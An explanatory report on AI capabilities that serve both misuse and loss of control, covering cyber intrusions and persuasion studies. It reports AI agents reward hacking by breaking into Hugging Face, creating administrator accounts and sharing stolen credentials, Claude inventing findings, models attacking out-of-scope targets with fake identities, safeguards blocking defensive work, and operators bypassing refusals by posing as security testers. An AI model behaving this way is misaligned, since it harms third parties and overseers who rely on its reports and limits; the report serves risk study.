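# Capabilities that serve both AI misuse and loss of control

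## Two routes to harm and the capabilities they share

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause serious harm in two broad ways. A person can deliberately use a system to hurt others, or a system can act in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. Several abilities that AI models have recently acquired, such as finding flaws in software and persuading people, can contribute to both kinds of harm. Companies and government institutes test new models for these abilities, and the overlap affects how testers should interpret the results and which danger they should examine first.

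### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write convincing scam messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that such criminal uses are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

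Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers and users did not intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal. Misalignment can also be more serious, as when a model exploits a loophole or conceals information because doing so advances a goal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes such cases from ordinary errors. Strong capabilities make these goal-directed cases much more dangerous.

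Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In a hypothetical example, a model copies itself to servers its developer does not run and keeps working there after the developer has tried to shut it down. Experts disagree sharply about the risk. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Some present-day misbehaviour would come close to meeting that definition. The first definition is stricter, which keeps loss of control separate from everyday misalignment.

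Loss of control is an outcome that either misuse or misalignment could cause. A person could in principle cause it deliberately, and Bengio and colleagues mention malice, a belief that less human control over AI would be good, and emotional attachment to AI systems as motives. The more common worry is that a misaligned model would undermine control without anyone directing it to. Control can also erode gradually without any hostile act, as people come to rely on AI for decisions they no longer understand, but specific dangerous capabilities matter less in that case.

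### What each kind of harm requires

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control. The model must have capabilities that could undermine human control. It must have a harmful propensity, meaning that it readily uses those capabilities to do harm unprompted. And it must have the opportunity, because people have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access it needs. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (an energy grid or a financial network, for example), the channels through which the model can act, and its permissions, such as authority to run code or make payments. A model with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources or copy itself elsewhere, while a customer service chatbot would have no opportunity to do either.

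The matching conditions for misuse are a capable model, a person who intends harm, and that person's access to the model. Access may mean an ordinary account and a trick for getting past the model's refusals, or a downloaded copy. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of priorities for AI safety research, puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models cannot effectively impose the misuse safeguards that closed models carry.

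The two sets of conditions share only the capable model. No test of the model can measure the intent of a person who might misuse it, but testers can study the model's own propensity, if imperfectly. Opportunity also differs, because for misuse it depends on who can reach the model, and for loss of control it depends on what the model can reach. A company that lets only its own engineers use a new model has largely prevented misuse by outsiders, but if those engineers let the model run code across the company's servers, the opportunity for loss of control is large. A free public chatbot with no tools is open to misuse by anyone but has little opportunity to act on its own. The two kinds of opportunity overlap somewhat, because a criminal who wants a model to break into a network must also connect it to tools, but the criminal can supply those.

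Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyzes both misuse and loss of control by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. In the underlying framework, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the threat source for misuse is external malicious actors, and for loss of control it is the model's own propensity to undermine control.

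A risk assessment can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a deployment that evaluators assess under restricted access but that later gains more powerful tools or different users. The new tools let the model do more unprompted, and the new users may include someone who intends harm. Yet according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and propensities and address deployment context less systematically.

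Some experimental evidence supports treating capability as only one condition among several. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, which roughly takes the place of the deployment environment in Bengio and colleagues' account. They multiplied the three scores, so a low score on any one lowers the total. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model completed a risky objective without a monitoring model catching it. The total scores correlated with average failure rates at 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. The 0.84 correlation calls for some caution because each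 simulated case combined a motive, a capability and a form of evasion from the same list that produced the scores, so some agreement was built in. Across individual models and scenarios, the correlation was 0.57.

### Origin of the idea

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a testing plan based on two ways a model's capabilities can lead to harm. The researchers, who included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as universities and independent centres, observed that developers could train a model with dangerous skills, such as deception, cyber offense or weapons design, without meaning to. People could then misuse those skills, or the model could use them harmfully because its alignment had failed. The plan therefore combined dangerous capability evaluations, which would measure what a model can do, with alignment evaluations,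 which would measure its propensity to use those capabilities for harm.

Shevlane and colleagues also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be "sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse and/or misalignment". By extreme harm they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because the rule assumes misuse, misalignment or both, an evaluator does not have to show that anyone intends harm or that the model is misaligned. The evaluator only has to judge whether the model's capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, a condition that misuse and loss of control share.

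The two routes to harm require different remedies. Before deploying such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. These remedies already overlapped a little in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues wanted alignment evaluations to check, among other things, whether a model resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities.

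Whether a set of capabilities is sufficient also depends on what help the model has. The riskiest scenarios combine several capabilities, and a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply one that the model lacks. Skills that suffice when an experienced criminal fills the gaps may fall well short for a model acting alone. Tests for misuse therefore tend to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can do, while tests for loss of control measure unaided performance, what the model achieves from start to finish with no human help.

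The idea has since spread beyond model testing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds. They separated "dangerous capabilities" from "weapons and cyberattacks" because a weapon needs a human to wield it, whereas a dangerous capability can do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated that, if current practices continue, these capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as one that kills more than a million people. Saeri and colleagues present such figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

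### Four shared capabilities and some that lean to one side

A shared capability is one that helps both a human attacker and a misaligned model. Four stand out, and all are on Singapore AISI's list of capabilities that could undermine human control.

Cyber offense is the ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems. A criminal can use it to break into a company, and a misaligned model could use it to break out of its confined environment. Persuasion is useful for fraud and propaganda, and it could also help a model talk an engineer into granting it access. Criminals use money, computing power and accounts to run their operations, and a model would need to acquire the same resources to run copies of itself outside its developer's reach. Shevlane and colleagues imagined a model that earns money from online piecework or ransomware and spends it on cloud computing. A model that can work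 alone for long periods lets an attacker delegate a long operation with little supervision, and the same ability would let a misaligned model carry out a plan that no one is directing.

In July 2026, Singapore AISI found growing evidence for all the capabilities on its list but, following Bengio and colleagues, still judged them insufficient for a loss of control. The table lists the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues consider relevant to loss of control, with shortened descriptions, and adds how a human attacker could use each one.

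| Capability | Description | Use to a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using many tools | Running an operation with fewer people |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Fraud and impersonation |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Choosing the approach most likely to work on a victim |
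| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its context, for example that a test is under way | Little |
| Oversight evasion | Circumventing or disabling monitoring | Some, if it hides abuse from the developer |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to act or to hold beliefs | Fraud and propaganda |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Malicious software that keeps itself running |

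Cyber offense and resource acquisition don't have their own rows in the table. Bengio and colleagues include both under persistence, a model's ability to keep operating when people try to shut it down. Offensive cyber skills could deter or block those people, and a model that copies itself needs hardware to run on.

Some capabilities clearly serve one route more than the other. Help with biological weapons, for example, mostly serves misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons. The physical work still requires people and a laboratory, and Shevlane and colleagues specified human assistance in their example of a model assembling a bioweapon. However, Huang and colleagues count skill with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats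 among the capabilities that a misaligned model could use to cause severe harm.

The ability to hide behaviour from overseers, by contrast, matters more for loss of control than for misuse. A fraudster gains little extra from a model that can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test. But if a model is misaligned, this ability could determine whether anyone notices the misalignment in time.

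### The choice facing evaluators

Evaluators have limited staff and time, and public bodies have set different priorities. Uuk and colleagues note that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its remit.

Some would test for misuse first because people who intend harm already use AI, whereas the evidence on loss of control is harder to interpret. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. They warn that overestimating the risk could distract regulators from more immediate and measurable harms, and that underestimating it could leave safeguards behind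 capabilities.

Others reply that the same tests serve both risks, so money spent testing for one also provides information about the other. Uuk and colleagues make this point about persuasion and autonomous replication, and call investment in testing them "multipurpose". They still want to analyse misuse and loss of control separately, while some critics would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. The dispute is over whether the capabilities overlap enough that evaluators don't have to choose between testing for misuse and testing for loss of control.

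## Cyber offense

AI models' cyber capabilities have already led to real break-ins through both misuse and loss of control. Spies and criminals have directed AI models to attack governments and companies, and in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. The attacks went through much the same stages, which makes them easier to compare.

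### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network. Attackers rarely reach the data or machine they want in one step, so security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. The table describes five common stages and what a person, or a misaligned model acting without human direction, could gain from each.

| Stage | What it involves | Use to a criminal or spy | Use to a model acting on its own |
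|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finding out which systems a target runs and who uses them | Choosing victims and weak points | Learning which machines, tools and accounts are within reach |
| Entry | Getting a first foothold through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee | Access to a closed network | Access to an outside system, or a way out of its own confined environment |
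| Gaining privileges | Turning limited access into an administrator's powers | Reading protected files and creating new accounts | Permissions that its developer withheld |
| Moving between systems | Using one compromised machine to reach others | Getting from an unimportant computer to a valuable one | More machines to work from, possibly including those that monitor it |
| Taking data | Copying information out of the network | Secrets to sell, use for extortion or pass to a government | Passwords, the answers to a task or, in the worst case, the files that make up the model |

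Many attackers also try to keep their access so that they can return. A spy can then read a ministry's email for months. A model that kept access to outside machines would be harder to shut down.

Usually, a criminal starts outside a network and has to break in, whereas a model working inside a company already runs on machines the company controls, often with an account and some tools, and first has to get past the controls that confine it. After that, the stages of the two attacks are nearly identical.

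### Two operations that people directed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that abused its Claude models. The operation was run by GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"), which Anthropic considers a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

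The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a scaffold they had built, which divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Each task looked harmless by itself, and Claude was not given the plan that connected them.

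Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings. Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a victim's database, and the operator's part took 5 to 20 minutes.

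The 80–90% figure is Claude's share of the effort, not the share of the operation that could have gone ahead without people. People still decided whom to attack and what to steal. Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A model acting alone would have no one to check its work, although it could discover that a password was false by trying it.

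Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, and it notified victims and the authorities. GTG-1002 had mostly used freely available security-testing tools and focused its own engineering on connecting them to Claude. Anthropic therefore expected that groups with less money and experience could mount similar attacks.

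By September 2026 Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, worked in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them, GTG-20006, was an espionage campaign that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Its planning, reconnaissance or live attacks involved more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies.

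GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. Automated workflows set up the websites and servers for fraudulent emails, sent the emails and monitored for responses from victims. Other workflows sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products began to detect the group's malware, agents rebuilt it until it evaded detection. In the email operations, people stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows' instructions.

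The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days analysing, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

In GTG-1002, people approved individual steps of an attack, while in GTG-20006 much of their work was maintaining a process that ran by itself. Anthropic gives no percentage for the second operation, so it is unclear how much the human share of the work fell. People still set the targets, reviewed what the AI had taken, and gave direct instructions for some of the break-ins.

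Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models, and it selected these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common such operations are. The cases may understate what attackers could do with the strongest models, because Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards. The attackers used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were enough for very large thefts. In one criminal case, attackers broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

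### An intrusion that no one ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the cyber abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's technical account of the incident, agents running on these models began to reach the public internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run its service. The research model accounted for most of the activity.

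The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. Most of them failed, but the agents still breached Hugging Face because they could replace a failed attempt very quickly. The unreliability that troubled GTG-1002's operators may therefore protect victims less than it seems to, since an attacker that can make thousands of failed attempts needs only a few successes.

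The agents were cheating to pass the test. Developers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI found that reward hacking became more likely when agents worked for a long time on very hard tasks. The agents showed some restraint towards Hugging Face's systems. Whenever they sent a destructive command to its cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

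OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided to let the run continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator powers over an internal service. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the incident began. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

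### Telling the two kinds of attack apart

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, when OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network led to an investigation, and on 20 July the company connected its agents to the break-in. It told the public on 21 July.

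The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because it knew an attacker had them. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server. That evidence showed where some of the activity came from, but not why it happened. A rogue employee, or an outsider who had taken over OpenAI's machines, could have left the same server name. OpenAI had to examine the agents' instructions and reasoning to establish that no one had ordered the attack.

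The victim of a cyberattack can often tell from the pace of the activity whether an AI did the work. At their peak, the copies of Claude used by GTG-1002 sent several requests per second, which no human operator could do by hand. The pace does not show whether a person wanted the attack, because the evidence for that is in the instructions the model received, which the victim normally cannot see.

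An attacker's behaviour offers only weak clues about who or what is behind an attack. A search for test answers looks odd for a criminal, but a spy might also copy datasets and code from an AI company. A spy would also have reason to avoid destructive commands, since damage attracts attention. OpenAI observed that its agents behaved much like human groups in coordinated attacks. Anthropic, writing about human attackers, warned that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

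Whether a person ordered the attack or a model acted without orders, the victim first has to close the entry point and replace the stolen passwords. After that, the police or a government can pursue anyone who ordered the attack, but if no one did, the urgent task is to find the developer and have the model stopped. Both companies in the July incident kept detailed records and cooperated. But if an attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, no company has a record of the instructions, and outsiders may never find out whether the model exceeded them.

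AI models also have trouble telling attackers from defenders. Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in its response, but Forlini reports that their safeguards blocked much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The next table compares the three cases by the features that an outside investigator would most want to know.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | OpenAI–Hugging Face |
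|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | Human operators | Human operators | The agents, while looking for test answers |
| Who supervised | People approved the main steps | People mainly adjusted automated workflows | No one supervised the intrusion |
| Aim | Intelligence from companies and governments | Military and diplomatic intelligence, drone technology | A passing result on a test |
| What stopped it | Anthropic detected the activity and banned the accounts | Anthropic disrupted the operation | OpenAI halted the tests after an internal alert, about six days after the break-in |

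Victims would have learned little about the first two rows from their own records. The last row shows how much depended on the company running the model. Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002 by closing its accounts. In July, OpenAI was running the models itself, so there was no customer to cut off. It had to rely on its own monitoring in place of the work Anthropic's misuse team did in the other cases, and that monitoring came too late to protect Hugging Face.

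### How far models get without human help

Controlled tests give a better idea of what models can do than the incidents, which happened under particular conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models perform unaided on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

On 1 December 2026 AISI released results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

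GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cyber range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

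The result continues a trend that has repeatedly been faster than AISI estimated. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also tracked the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It was then doubling about every eight months.

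AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives a shorter estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. If steady, that rate would produce a nearly sixfold increase in a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already exceeded the faster trend. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the collection, which take experts eight to 12 hours.

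These estimates have wide margins because the collection has only those six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI based many task lengths on expert estimates instead of timing people. The newest models also do so well that the collection can no longer measure their limits. AISI capped the computing each model could use, which lowers scores but keeps them comparable. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose by about the same amount each time researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. A well-funded attacker could therefore get more out of a model than a test with capped computing suggests, and so could a misaligned model that gained access to a lot of computing power.

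Zero Energy also has important limits, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range had automated defences but no security team monitoring for attacks and responding to them. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The models started without passwords, but a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

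Some of these limits weaken the evidence about misuse more than the evidence about loss of control. The accidental foothold makes the result less informative about a criminal who has to break in from outside, but it matters less for a model that already works inside a company's network and so has a foothold. The disabled safeguards also matter more for misuse, because members of the public would face those safeguards, whereas OpenAI's agents in July ran without them. The absence of a security team weakens the evidence about both, since defenders who notice and respond in time can stop either a criminal or a misaligned model.

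An outside test suggests that the models are still worse at avoiding detection than at attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI cyber evaluation company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in both network attack simulations and finding and exploiting flaws, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 85%. In evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with Zero Energy, where AISI's models had a head start and no human opponents. Together, the results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is dangerous to many real systems but that strong, actively monitored defences may still stop it.

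Attackers may soon have comparable tools without a company's safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match the closed models of July 2026 between November 2026 and February 2027. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the pace of progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

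### Groups of cooperating agents

In the July incident, agents on separate test tasks began to share discoveries, tools and stolen passwords, although no one had set them up to cooperate. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking systems without authorisation. It predicts that human attackers will deliberately use such groups for more sophisticated attacks than the one on Hugging Face, and considers this a "credible near-term threat" to businesses.

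A group of agents can do more than its members could separately, because each agent can start from what the others have found. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, where AISI tested it without outside help. But in July, one of its agents read protected data at Hugging Face using a password that another agent had shared. Testing one agent at a time can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a group.

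Part of OpenAI's forecast has already come true, since attackers now use groups of agents. GTG-1002 ran several copies of Claude together in 2025, and Anthropic found that attackers in its 2026 cases used groups of agents for reconnaissance, break-ins and theft. Anyone can now download software that coordinates agents in this way. GTG-1002, however, relied on a scaffold designed by people to assign the tasks. The agents in July organised much of the work themselves, and OpenAI expects attackers to refine groups of this self-organising kind.

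How soon they will do so is less certain. OpenAI gives no date or probability, and its agents had advantages that most criminals lack, including large computing budgets and a research model trained to persist and to cooperate with other agents. But that model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a group of agents like this does not seem to require an exceptionally large model. The forecast is plausible for well-funded groups, especially state-backed ones, and more speculative for ordinary criminals.

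### Stealing test answers and escaping control

A sceptic could still object that stealing test answers is far from escaping human control. The agents had a narrow aim that came from the task OpenAI gave them. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders that marked their work. It also describes the incident as an outlier that arose from an unusual combination of circumstances, including tasks that may have been impossible to solve.

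The incident was not loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI regained control within days. It halted the tests on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. An agent whose only goal is to finish a test also has no obvious reason to keep running once the test is over. The incident comes much closer to meeting Uuk and colleagues' broader definition, because OpenAI had neither predicted nor directed what its agents did.

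The objection is weaker as an argument about capability. Escaping a confined environment, gaining administrator access and moving between systems take the same skills whether the goal is to get test answers or to avoid shutdown. The agents also used these skills against OpenAI's own research systems, where staff on 20 July removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI has found no sign that the agents meant to resist its control, but a model that did would need such power over its developer's systems.

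The agents' narrow aim is not especially reassuring, because it is so ordinary. They needed only a task they could not complete honestly and a willingness to cheat, not a hostile goal or a wish to survive. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This shows that the motive is common, but not that similar intrusions are, since most cheating is far less serious than breaking into another company.

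AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cyber tests in which the model attacked targets outside its assignment, sometimes by using fake identities to deceive software developers. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI simulated every action and had turned off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. The results therefore show what the model attempts without those safeguards, but not how often it would succeed against real people.

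## Persuasion

Whether a model's fake identities would fool people depends on how persuasive it is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts deception as part of persuasion. The broader definition suits a comparison of misuse and loss of control, because a fraudster or a misaligned model could use honest reasons, lies or both. But giving honest reasons and deceiving people are different tasks, and a model that is good at one may not be good at the other.

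### Many opinions or one action

Mass persuasion means shifting many people's opinions slightly. Targeted persuasion means getting one particular person to do one thing, such as approve a payment.

Propaganda relies on mass persuasion. A government that wants to influence a foreign election does not care which voters change their minds, and a small average effect may be enough. If ten million people see its messages and 1% of them switch sides, it has changed 100,000 votes.

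Fraud relies on targeted persuasion. A scammer who impersonates a company's chief executive needs a clerk to make one transfer, and the clerk's other opinions don't matter. But most fraudsters can choose among many victims. If one person in 1,000 falls for a message, a criminal who sends 100,000 messages will find about 100 victims.

A misaligned model would also rely mostly on targeted persuasion, but it would have far fewer people to try, because it would need someone with the right access. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes five scenarios inside an AI company. In one, an engineer accepts code that contains a weakness. In another, a security analyst suppresses important alerts, and in a third, a senior security engineer helps to smuggle out the files that make up the model. If only three people can grant the access the model needs, and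 it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of persuading each of them, its chance of persuading at least one is about 0.3%. A failed attempt could also alert the other two. Mass persuasion might help a misaligned model in the long run, for example by turning the public against AI regulation, but it would be a slow way to get specific access, such as an administrator's password.

Levy and colleagues divide such an attack into three steps: the person and the model must discuss the matter, the model must try to persuade the person, and it must succeed. These steps roughly match opportunity, propensity and capability. Most persuasion studies measure only the last step, because the researchers arrange the conversation and tell the model what to argue.

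*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour, such as signing petitions and donating money. But the effect of a conversation on people's opinions could be unrelated to its effect on their actions, so a model's score in an opinion study is an uncertain guide to whether it could get someone to act.

### AI models against expert persuaders

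In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, covering almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments were on political opinions. In those three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

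The study was set up to help the human experts do well. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy positions themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The best could win £1,000. Another group came from a tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change people's minds. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with the control group.

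| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

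The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI's factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims shifted opinions further. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

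This combination is attractive to a propagandist, because a model can produce many claims cheaply and they need not be true. If a fraudster's model poses as a person, instant replies of 300 words would give it away. At a human pace, it would lose its advantage over coached elite debaters but still match them, and a criminal could run thousands of such conversations at once. A misaligned model that works openly as a company's assistant has no reason to hide its speed, and its colleagues expect long, detailed answers.

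The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity, or to the control chatbot. Compared with the control, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

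This result is closer to what a fraudster or a misaligned model would need, because the model had to get people to do a specific thing with real money. However, the money was a small windfall and the cause was good. The experiment also measured an average across many people, which is more relevant to a fraudster with a long list of victims than to a misaligned model that needs to persuade one particular security engineer.

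Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Such fading is a serious problem for propaganda, whose effect has to last until people vote unless it can reach them repeatedly. It matters much less for fraud, since the victim only has to believe the story until the money is gone. A misaligned model might likewise need an engineer's agreement only for the minute it takes to approve a change. If the engineer had second thoughts the next day, the change might already have had its intended effect.

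### Covert persuasion in everyday use

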